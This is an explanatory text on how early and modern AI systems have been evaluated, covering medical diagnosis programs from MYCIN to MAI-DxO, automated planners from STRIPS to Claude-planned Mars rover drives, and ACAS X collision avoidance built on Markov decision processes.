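The raters found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent, and the student scored 30 percent. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, but so did three of the faculty specialists and the doctors who had treated the patients. The treating doctors often did so by prescribing several drugs when one or none would have been enough.

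MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, so the trial shows that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but is only weak evidence that it was better. The raters found even the best specialist's prescriptions unacceptable more than a third of the time, which shows how little the experts agreed with one another.

MYCIN's developers removed its medical rules and reused the rest, called EMYCIN, as a framework for other expert systems, including one that interpreted lung function tests. Each new system needed its own rules.

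### Pathfinder

Pathfinder returned to using probability, and helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases from what they saw under a microscope. More than 60 diseases can affect a lymph node, some harmless and others cancerous, and mistakes in diagnosis are common. David Heckerman's dissertation, available as *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), cites studies in which nonspecialists disagreed with experts on these diagnoses as much as half the time.

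Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that he, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani built the first version assuming that findings were independent given the disease, although they knew this was false. That version worked well enough that they founded a company, Intellipath, to build similar systems for every type of tissue.

A later version used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which findings depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each. Specifying every dependence among 100 features would have been too much for any expert, so Heckerman had the expert compare pairs of easily confused diseases and consider only the features that help tell them apart. The finished network still needed about 14,000 probabilities, which took the expert around 40 hours to supply.

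In 1992 Heckerman and Nathwani reported a comparison of the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to a specialist. On an expert's scale from 0 to 10, the simpler version averaged about 8 and the network about 9. The trial measured the benefit of the extra modelling but, unlike the trials in Leeds and at Stanford, did not compare the program with practising doctors.

As with Deep Blue, the success of these three programs is weak evidence of whether a general method was near, because all their information about disease came from patient records or from specialists who spent many hours supplying it.

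### Why so few doctors used them

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown whether doctors would accept MYCIN or it would improve patients' care, and that legal and cost questions remained open. MYCIN never entered routine use.

Data entry was an obvious problem. Hospitals in the 1970s kept most records on paper, so a doctor had to type in the patient's details. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, opens with instructions on which keys to press to end an answer or delete a word. A consultation could take half an hour or more, for advice that a specialist might give over the telephone in a few minutes.

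The knowledge also went out of date. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's good results partly to its frequent updates, and new drugs and newly reported side effects would have required more updates for as long as anyone used the program. Bayesian systems also needed a lot of work from experts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) attributes their limited adoption to the work of obtaining detailed probabilities. Horvitz, who had worked on Pathfinder, co-wrote the paper.

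Liability made hospitals cautious too. If a doctor followed bad advice from a program, or ignored good advice, it was unclear how a court would divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developers.

The timing of advice also matters. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a randomised trial with simulated patients, general practitioners diagnosed cases of chest pain, abdominal pain and breathlessness. They were more accurate if they saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began asking questions. Seeing a list after they had gathered their information made no clear difference. A program that needs all the findings before it can answer is therefore likely to answer too late to help much.

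Finally, accuracy at one hospital doesn't guarantee accuracy at another. Other hospitals tried the Leeds program and generally could not match the original results. Diseases vary in frequency from place to place, and doctors may describe the same finding differently. Suppose the patient in the earlier example goes to a hospital where one in 20 such patients has appendicitis instead of one in eight. The same two findings now give a probability of about 0.14, below the threshold of 0.22. A program that still used the old frequency would recommend surgery when the surgeon should wait.

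Programs can now read patient data directly from electronic records, so no one has to type it in. The Epic Sepsis Model uses these records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals have installed its second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports how that version performed on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In tests outside the company that makes the model, the first version's AUC had ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

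Despite the higher AUC, many of the second version's alerts were false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. If 5 percent of patients develop it, and a model flags 80 percent of them and 15 percent of everyone else, then by Bayes' theorem only about 22 percent of the flagged patients have sepsis. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop responding. The researchers advised each hospital to test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts, but hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them first. Hospitals seem to have adopted the Epic model more because it is part of their record system and guidelines recommend screening than because it is accurate.

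### Language models that pay for tests

Most tests of language models in medicine supply all the facts at once. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes an objection from Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Nori and colleagues, also at Microsoft, designed a test that is closer to the surgeon's problem because it charges for information.

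"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, using a scale that physicians wrote. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and tests cost what one large US health system charged in 2023.

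The researchers also built MAI-DxO, a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses with probabilities, another picks the tests that best separate them, and the others challenge the leading diagnosis, object to expensive tests and check for errors. Choosing tests this way resembles calculating a test's value, but without the tables of probabilities that Pathfinder's developers had to supply.

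For comparison, 21 general physicians with a median of 12 years' experience worked on the 56 most recent cases. The models' results are for all 304 cases.

| | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | 2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | 2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | 7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9 | 2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9 | 4,735 |
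| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5 | 7,184 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 treated an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel put a question about hand sanitiser to the patient before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

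Going from the limited budget to several panels costs about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the diagnosis would improve the patient's treatment. The researchers did not measure this, so the table can't show which version is best.

The comparison with physicians has weaknesses, several of which Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and the researchers barred them from looking anything up because the answers were online. None of the patients was healthy, so the test could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. The gatekeeper had access to the correct diagnosis, so the results it made up could have hinted at the answer. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, both real and made up, and found none that gave the diagnosis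 away.

A later version of the study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, addressed some of these objections. The physicians could use textbooks and the internet. They got 36 percent of the journal cases right, compared with 83 percent for MAI-DxO. On 325 emergency cases drawn from hospital records, the figures were 47 and 80 percent. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that these records leave out patients who had no clear final diagnosis or who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, the scores on this set are approximate.

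Most of the accuracy came from the underlying models. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt diagnosed 78.9 percent of the journal cases correctly at about $8,400 per case. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. MAI-DxO helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4 percent to nearly 69 percent.

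This makes the result stronger evidence about general methods than MYCIN's was, because MYCIN's developers wrote rules for particular infections, while GPT-5 is a general-purpose model that needed only a short prompt to do well here. But it isn't evidence that the model can handle wholly unfamiliar tasks, because language models' training text includes medical writing. Nori and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply remembering the answers, and MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended.

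The low cost may not carry over to language models in general. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. When Nori and colleagues ran o3 without the panel, the cost was about 2.6 times the physicians'. A model seems to need explicit instructions to weigh what a test costs against what it might reveal.

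### From case files to patients

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real records from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there and at Harvard Medical School gave an OpenAI reasoning model the written information doctors had at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

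The model worked from text alone, and the patients had already been treated, so its answers could not affect their care. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. David Reich of the Mount Sinai Health System, who was not involved, thought the technology might be ready for use, but said nobody yet knew how to bring it into clinical work in a way that improves care.

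Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess with consenting patients, who will use it alongside their normal treatment. Researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. Yu and colleagues made much the same comparison for MYCIN, though from written summaries. To find out whether patients do better, researchers would have to let the advice influence treatment for some patients and not for others, then compare the two groups' outcomes.

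## Automated planning in logistics and on spacecraft

Planners are programs that find long sequences of actions in which each action changes what is possible afterwards. An army needs such a sequence to move its equipment overseas, as does a spacecraft photographing asteroids, whereas MYCIN and Pathfinder each advised on one decision at a time. Researchers in automated planning have mostly tried to write programs that work on many kinds of task, unlike Deep Blue's designers, who built a machine for one game. A person describes the task in a formal language, and the same planner can then handle parcels, satellites or lifts without changes to its code.

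### Writing down a planning task

The usual way of describing a task comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which dates from 1971. A state is a set of facts, and anything outside the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. A delivery task needs three actions:

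| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel in a city | Parcel in that city, truck in that city | Parcel in truck | Parcel in that city |
| Drive from one city to another | Truck in the first city | Truck in the second city | Truck in the first city |
| Unload the parcel in a city | Parcel in truck, truck in that city | Parcel in that city | Parcel in truck |

Suppose the truck and the parcel are both in Lyon, and the goal is to have the parcel in Paris. The planner can't start by unloading, because the parcel is not in the truck. It can load the parcel, drive to Paris and unload, and those three actions are a plan. After each one, the planner works out the new state by a simple rule:

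new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

In 1998 Drew McDermott, who had underestimated Deep Blue, and his colleagues introduced the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that planners from different research groups could work on identical tasks. In PDDL, the loading action looks like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
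  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, so these four lines cover every parcel, truck and city. A collection of actions like this is called a domain. A second file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. A user can go from one parcel to fifty by changing only the second file, but planning for satellites requires a new domain.

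The delivery domain omits fuel, drivers' hours and truck capacity, so a planner might put a thousand parcels in one truck and the plan would still be correct according to the file. Whoever writes the domain has to decide which facts matter and state them all accurately.

### Getting a heuristic from the description

Even a modest delivery task has a huge number of states. With ten cities, ten trucks and twenty parcels, each truck can be in ten places and each parcel in twenty (any of the cities or trucks), which makes about 10^36 combinations. The planner therefore needs a heuristic, and since nobody devises one by hand for each new task, as people did for A*, it has to compute one from the task description.

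One very successful way to estimate the distance to the goal is to ignore everything that actions delete. In this relaxed version of the task, a truck that drives from Lyon to Paris ends up in both cities, and a parcel loaded onto it in Lyon is also still in Lyon. The task becomes much easier because no action can undo the effects of another. The planner solves the relaxed task and uses the number of actions in the solution as its estimate.

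If the truck also has to end up back in Lyon, the shortest real plan has four actions: load, drive, unload and drive back. To estimate this number, the planner starts with the current facts and repeatedly adds every fact that the available actions could make true. The first round adds "truck in Paris" and "parcel in truck", and the second adds "parcel in Paris". Both goals are now true, because the planner never removed "truck in Lyon". It then works backwards to find which actions it needed. Unloading in Paris required loading the parcel and driving there, so the estimate is three actions, one fewer than the real plan needs.

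If no precondition requires a fact to be false, every real plan also works in the relaxed task, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. A* needs this property to guarantee an optimal solution. But finding the shortest relaxed plan can take too long, so planners approximate it. HSP, from 1998, estimates how many actions each goal needs separately and adds the results. If two parcels have to go from Lyon to Paris, it counts three actions for each and gets 6, although one drive can serve both and the real plan has 5. Fast Forward, which competed in 2000, builds a single relaxed plan in which the parcels share the drive, and gets 5. Neither planner guarantees the shortest plan, but many users only want one that works.

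Fast Forward computes its heuristic from the actions, starting state and goal that the user supplies, whereas Deep Blue's evaluation function was largely made by hand.

### Progress on the same tasks

Researchers have compared planners since 1998 at the International Planning Competition, which takes place every few years. The results don't directly measure progress, because the tasks and the computers have changed. To address this, in *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) collected 29 planners from past competitions, repaired old code where necessary, and ran them all on the same modern processors. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 gibibytes of memory per task. The tasks came from 42 domains, and the researchers used larger versions of the old tasks because the originals are often too easy for modern planners.

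These planners each solved more tasks than any earlier planner in the study:

| Competition year | Planner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox | 42 |
| 2000 | Fast Forward | 537 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 |
| 2011 | LAMA, new version | 781 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 |

Every planner ran on the same computers, so faster hardware can't explain the gains. Levitron solved almost 23 times as many tasks as BlackBox, but more than half of that increase came in the two years leading up to Fast Forward. None of the planners tested from the 2002, 2004 and 2006 competitions beat Fast Forward overall. From 2000 to 2023 the number of tasks solved rose by about 77 percent, and Lequen and colleagues describe the progress since 2008 as steady. The exact ratios depend on how the researchers scaled the tasks, and some early planners are missing because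 their source code was unavailable.

Some of the later gains came from combining existing methods. Saarplan is a portfolio, which runs several planning methods on a task in the hope that one will solve it, and Levitron combines two other planners. Older ideas also still work well. LAMA, which uses Fast Forward's heuristic along with others, outperformed every entrant in the 2023 competition's track for finding plans quickly.

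The study contains good evidence of transfer. Fast Forward solved 119 tasks in domains that first appeared in the 2008 competition, outperforming two of the selected planners from 2023. Its designers could not have tuned it for those domains because they appeared eight years later. This makes planning stronger evidence of a general method than chess was, although the method is general only across tasks that somebody has already written in PDDL.

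Individual planners also still do better in some domains than in others. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in a 2008 domain called Scanalyzer, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. Competitors could also be tempted to add knowledge of particular domains to a general method. Lequen and colleagues left out the SGPlan family because they found that its 2008 entry relied on such knowledge, which they considered unfair.

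### DART and the claim that it repaid DARPA

Competition organisers provide a formal description of the planning domain, but people with a practical planning problem may have no such description, as well as incomplete data and changing requirements. The US military was in this position after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when it had to move troops, vehicles, food and ammunition to Saudi Arabia.

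The contractor BBN and its partners developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) just before and during Desert Shield, the military build-up. DART let planners generate, evaluate and change transport plans quickly. BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) records that an initial version supported transportation planning in both Desert Shield and Desert Storm, the war that followed.

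People did the planning with DART. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) lists dozens of functions for working with plans. Users could edit records of what had to move, set the capacities of ships, aircraft and ports, and simulate the transport. They could view the results on maps and graphs, for example to compare a port's workload with its capacity. BBN's report separately treats SOCAP, a later demonstration in the same research programme, which used an automatic plan generator called SIPE-2. DART's usefulness therefore probably owed at least as much to its databases, simulations and graphics as to automated planning.

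DART is famous mainly for the claim that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) contains an early version, stating that DART "reportedly more than offset" the money the agency had put into AI research over that period. The passage gives no source or figure for the savings. Elsewhere the assessment puts the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994. It does not give DARPA's own share over the 30 years, but the savings would probably have had to reach hundreds of millions of dollars to exceed it.

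The claim grew as people repeated it. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited the Commerce assessment but dropped the word "reportedly" and extended the claim from DARPA's spending to all US government investment in AI research. He was introducing a volume of papers from the planning programme that counted DART as its first demonstration, so he had an interest in the claim. A later version attributes the claim to Victor Reis, a director of DARPA, and adds that the repayment took only a few months.

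None of these accounts includes a calculation, which would require estimating what the deployment would have cost without DART and how much of DART depended on the 30 years of research. The military's use of DART is well documented, but the repayment is an official's estimate at best. The Commerce assessment gives a more definite result for AALPS, a program for loading military aircraft, which cut the time to prepare and change cargo loads from about a week to about an hour.

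### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Operators normally control a spacecraft by sending it a list of commands, each with an exact time. In May 1999 NASA instead tested a program called Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft it had launched the previous October to try out new technology. The program received goals, such as taking pictures for navigation or running the engine for a certain number of hours, and worked out the commands on board.

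*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three main parts of Remote Agent. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. The executive broke each task into commands and carried them out. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed, then suggested a repair. If the repair did not work, the executive could request a new plan.

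Actions in plain STRIPS have no duration, but a spacecraft has to do several things at once and at the right times. Remote Agent's planner therefore worked with tasks that had start and end times, and with constraints between them. To meet the goal of finding the spacecraft's position, for example, the model required pictures of certain asteroids, which the planner obtained from the navigation software as a list of targets. Since the camera had to point at an asteroid while photographing it, the planner might have to add a turn before the pictures. It kept adding tasks and constraints until the plan was complete, going back to try another choice when it could not continue. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, using about a quarter of the spacecraft's processor.

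The experiment began on May 17. By about 7 a.m. the next day, it was clear that Remote Agent had failed to switch off the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The programmers had left out a safeguard that would have prevented this. The fault depended on exact timing and had never appeared on the ground, even though the same situation had arisen there thousands of times. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team stopped the experiment after achieving about 70 percent of its objectives.

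Two years earlier, researchers had found an error of exactly the same form in Remote Agent with SPIN, a tool that explores the possible orders of events in a model of a program. Ordinary testing tries only some of those orders, so Bernard and colleagues recommended formal verification for the parts that future missions would reuse.

The team wrote a correction and, in about ten hours, designed and tested a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. Deep Space 1's managers approved the scenario but refused to send the correction because it had not been tested enough. During the second run, on May 21, the team simulated several failures, including a thruster failure. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, and correctly traced another problem to a sensor rather than the device it was measuring.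 A real but harmless problem also occurred when a message about the ion engine went missing, which left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state.

The Remote Agent team concluded that the experiment had met all its objectives. It showed that an onboard planner could run a spacecraft for short periods and recover from failures. But Remote Agent controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, and it recovered only from failures that its developers had chosen and modelled in advance.

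### The cost of the models

Remote Agent's developers expected other missions to reuse its planning, execution and diagnosis programs, but each mission would need its own models. Development records indicate how much work these models took. The developers filed 580 problem reports in two years, 233 of them about the planner. About 45 percent of the planner's reports concerned its model of the spacecraft, while fewer than 10 percent concerned the general search program.

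Many of the planner's problems appeared only in the last four months. For example, the team had tested it on turns of up to 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. Shortening the main scenario from six days to two also removed slack between activities, so the planner had to undo earlier choices more often and sometimes ran out of time. The team redesigned the scenario to avoid the worst of these cases. It calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 percent of the points where it might have to replan, and prepared a procedure for such failures.

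Spacecraft engineers also had to pass their knowledge to the AI specialists who wrote the models. Bernard and colleagues call this transfer a common bottleneck and recommend tools that would let the engineers write models themselves. Even specifying the goals was, in their words, a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. The whole development cost about $8 million, including $3 million for the final phase that led to the flight.

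Some of this work applied beyond Deep Space 1. The models were fairly abstract, and most of them stayed valid when details of the spacecraft changed. The team could also pass on its methods, although by the 2000 report it was already rewriting the planner and Livingstone in another programming language. Remote Agent is therefore evidence that a planning method can move from one project to another, but only weak evidence about general intelligence, because people had to describe in advance everything the method would reason about.

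### Planning for the Mars rovers

Some of the same researchers worked on MAPGEN, which NASA used for the twin rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Operators had to write a new plan for each rover every Martian day, and the scientists usually asked for more observations than the rover had time or energy to make. According to NASA's summary of *MAPGEN*, the system combined an existing tool for editing plans with a constraint-based planner.

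Much of the software's usefulness came from keeping track of the constraints between activities. Suppose a heater must run for 20 minutes before a picture, the picture takes 10 minutes, and the rover must then drive for 90 minutes before a radio session at 3 p.m. The heater has to start by 1 p.m. If a planner moves the drive half an hour earlier, the software can move the heater's latest start to 12:30 or warn that the picture no longer fits. A person could do this for four activities, but would find it much harder for a full day's plan with many instruments and safety rules.

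MAPGEN ran on Earth under human control. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, calls it a mixed-initiative system, meaning that the software and its users build the plan together. SpaceNews quotes Ari Jónsson, one of the developers, as saying that people could still make the key decisions while the software enforced the rules and handled routine work. This arrangement suited a problem in which the rules were easier to write down than the goals. Flight engineers could specify how much power a camera uses, but scientists would have found it hard to quantify how much they preferred one rock to another.

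Perseverance, which landed in 2021, also carries its own scheduler. Planners on Earth can't know exactly how long each activity will take, so they leave spare time, much of which is wasted if the rover finishes early. The onboard scheduler can use the actual finishing times to rearrange the remaining activities. It considers activities in order of priority and doesn't revisit a placement during the same run. This can produce a worse schedule than a full search would, but it requires much less computing. People still supply the activities, their priorities and the rules that connect them.

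### Claude's routes on Mars

A scheduled drive still needs a route. Human drivers have traditionally planned it by studying pictures of the ground and marking waypoints, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance instead followed waypoints from a language model, driving 210 metres the first day and 246 the second.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says in its subtitle that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners." That claim is too strong, given what NASA and JPL's partners have published about the two drives.

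The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude that can interpret images. It used orbital photographs and ground-slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then chose the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path out of ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the specialised Rover Markup Language.

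Before Claude could do this, JPL's engineers had to give it data and experience gathered over years of driving the rover. Afterwards they ran its commands through a simulation of Perseverance, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a spacecraft reports about its condition. The drivers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one narrow corridor, they divided the route more finely because ground photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly. According to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, human drivers also planned the first stretch of the December 10 drive from the rover's own pictures.

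The rover's existing navigation software, AutoNav, steered around obstacles between waypoints; Claude did not steer. AutoNav could choose paths only inside areas marked on the map as "keep-in zones". A successful drive therefore tested the waypoints, the drivers' changes and AutoNav together. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports what would have happened if the rover had followed Claude's original route.

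The engineers did not have to describe the terrain as a list of preconditions and effects, as they would for a classical planner, which may save a great deal of work. But unlike a classical planner, whose output always obeys the rules in its model, a language model can write a route that breaks a rule it has been given, so the engineers needed the simulation and the drivers' review to catch mistakes.

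Claude also writes emails and computer programs, so its success is better evidence of a general method than Remote Agent's was. The evidence is still limited, because Claude planned only two drives, and experts prepared the information specifically for this task and corrected the result. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time. To test that estimate, JPL would need to time people planning similar drives with and without Claude, including the hours they spend preparing its information and checking its work.

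## Aircraft collision avoidance: decisions computed in advance

A rover's operators can spend hours checking a route before the rover moves, but pilots on course for a collision may have less than a minute to avoid it. The designers of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) therefore did most of the computation long before any flight. The aircraft carries a table of the results, which the system uses to choose its advice once a second.

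ACAS X fits the textbook definition of a rational agent unusually well. Its designers assigned a numerical penalty to each bad result, and the system selects the advice with the lowest expected penalty, given what its sensors have detected. This is the same as maximising expected utility, with penalties counted as negative values.

### TCAS and its hand-written rules

Airliners were involved in fatal mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Congress then required large passenger aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a warning system that works independently of air traffic control. Engineers wrote its logic as a large collection of if-then rules.

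TCAS extends each aircraft's current course in a straight line and calculates how soon the two will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers are small, it warns the pilot about the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. To choose the direction, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting five seconds later to allow for the pilot's reaction, and selects the one that gives more separation. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that gives the required separation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the required separation is 400 feet. Stopping the climb would not achieve this, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS issues that instruction rather than one to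 descend at 2,500 feet per minute.

In simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions.

But pilots don't always behave as the rules assume. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the crew that was following it. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

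TCAS also gave too many unnecessary alerts as the skies became busier. In some situations, more than 80 percent of its alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Reducing unnecessary alerts was difficult because changing one rule could affect safety and alert rates in ways that were hard to predict.

### Markov decision processes

The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It has four parts:

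| Part | Meaning | In the airliner version of ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| States | The possible situations | Relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally |
| Actions | The available choices | Vertical advisories, or no advisory |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is after each action | How both aircraft may move, and whether the pilot has responded |
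| Costs | How bad each result is | A large cost for a near collision, and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory |

In a Markov process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action, so the state must contain everything relevant about the past. The state includes the previous advisory because the system can't penalize a reversal without a record of what it last advised.

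Suppose the system has only one chance to alert. An alert costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000. The risk of collision is 0.002 without an alert and 0.0002 with one. The expected costs are

No alert: 0.002 × 1,000 = 2

Alert: 1 + 0.0002 × 1,000 = 1.2

The system should alert. If the risk is instead 0.0005 without an alert and 0.00005 with one, the expected losses are 0.5 and 1.05, so the system should stay silent. In both cases the alert removes 90 percent of the risk. If p is the risk without an alert, alerting reduces the expected loss from a collision by 900p but adds a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile when p is above 1/900, or about 0.0011.

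### The Bellman equation

In flight, the system can also wait and decide again a second later. The cost of waiting then depends on how well it will be able to decide next time. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this:

V(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

V(s) is the lowest expected cost the system can achieve from state s onwards. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads to state s′. The expression in brackets, usually written Q(s, a), is the expected cost of taking action a now and making the best decisions afterwards.

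In the first example, alerting cost 1.2 and staying silent cost 2. Now suppose the other aircraft, which engineers call the intruder, is at almost the same altitude, and it will be clear within a few seconds whether it will pass safely. Half the time the risk of collision falls to zero, and half the time it rises to 0.004. An alert at that point would still remove 90 percent of the risk, so the cost would be 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. Waiting therefore costs 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, which is less than the 1.2 for alerting now. The overall risk of collision is 0.0002 either way, but waiting halves the number of alerts.

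If the late alert removed only half the risk, its penalty would be 1 + 2 = 3. The penalty for waiting would then be 1.5, so the system should alert at once.

Plots of the best action in a simplified version of ACAS X show the same kind of delay when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. The delay followed from the costs and probabilities, without anyone writing a rule for it. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

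### Filling in the table

V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so the designers start where its value is known, at the moment of possible collision. The cost there is 1,000 if the aircraft have collided and 0 if they have not. From these values they calculate the cost of every action in every state one second earlier, keep the lowest cost for each state, and repeat for the second before that. This method, called dynamic programming, works backwards as minimax does in chess, but it averages the outcomes by probability, whereas in minimax an opponent chooses the worst one.

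Dynamic programming saves work because it calculates the value of each state only once, however many paths lead to it. With three possible movements each second, a 40-second encounter has 3^40, or about 10^19, possible paths. If there are 100,000 states for each second, the program calculates only 4 million values. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the real problem has up to 10 million states. Their program solved it in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer, and the table took up about 300 megabytes.

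The calculation is manageable only because the designers kept the number of variables small. If each variable has 20 possible values, five variables give 3.2 million combinations and seven give 1.28 billion. The airliner version advises only on vertical movement, so its designers reduced horizontal movement to one number, the time until the aircraft are dangerously close. In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos developed this way of separating what the system can control from what it can't.

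The table's advice is optimal only for the model. The designers had to divide continuous quantities such as altitude into steps, so the system interpolates between the steps. If real aircraft move differently from the modelled ones, the action listed in the table may not be the best one.

### When the intruder's position is uncertain

The transition probabilities cover uncertainty about what the aircraft will do next. The system may also be uncertain where the intruder is now, because sensor readings contain errors and transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's altitude, round the figures they send. A decision problem in which the current state is uncertain is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and it is much harder to solve exactly than one in which the state is known.

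ACAS X uses an approximation called QMDP. From the sensor readings it produces a set of possible states and gives each a probability b(s). It then looks up Q(s, a) for every possible state and picks the action with the lowest average:

best action = argmin over a of Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

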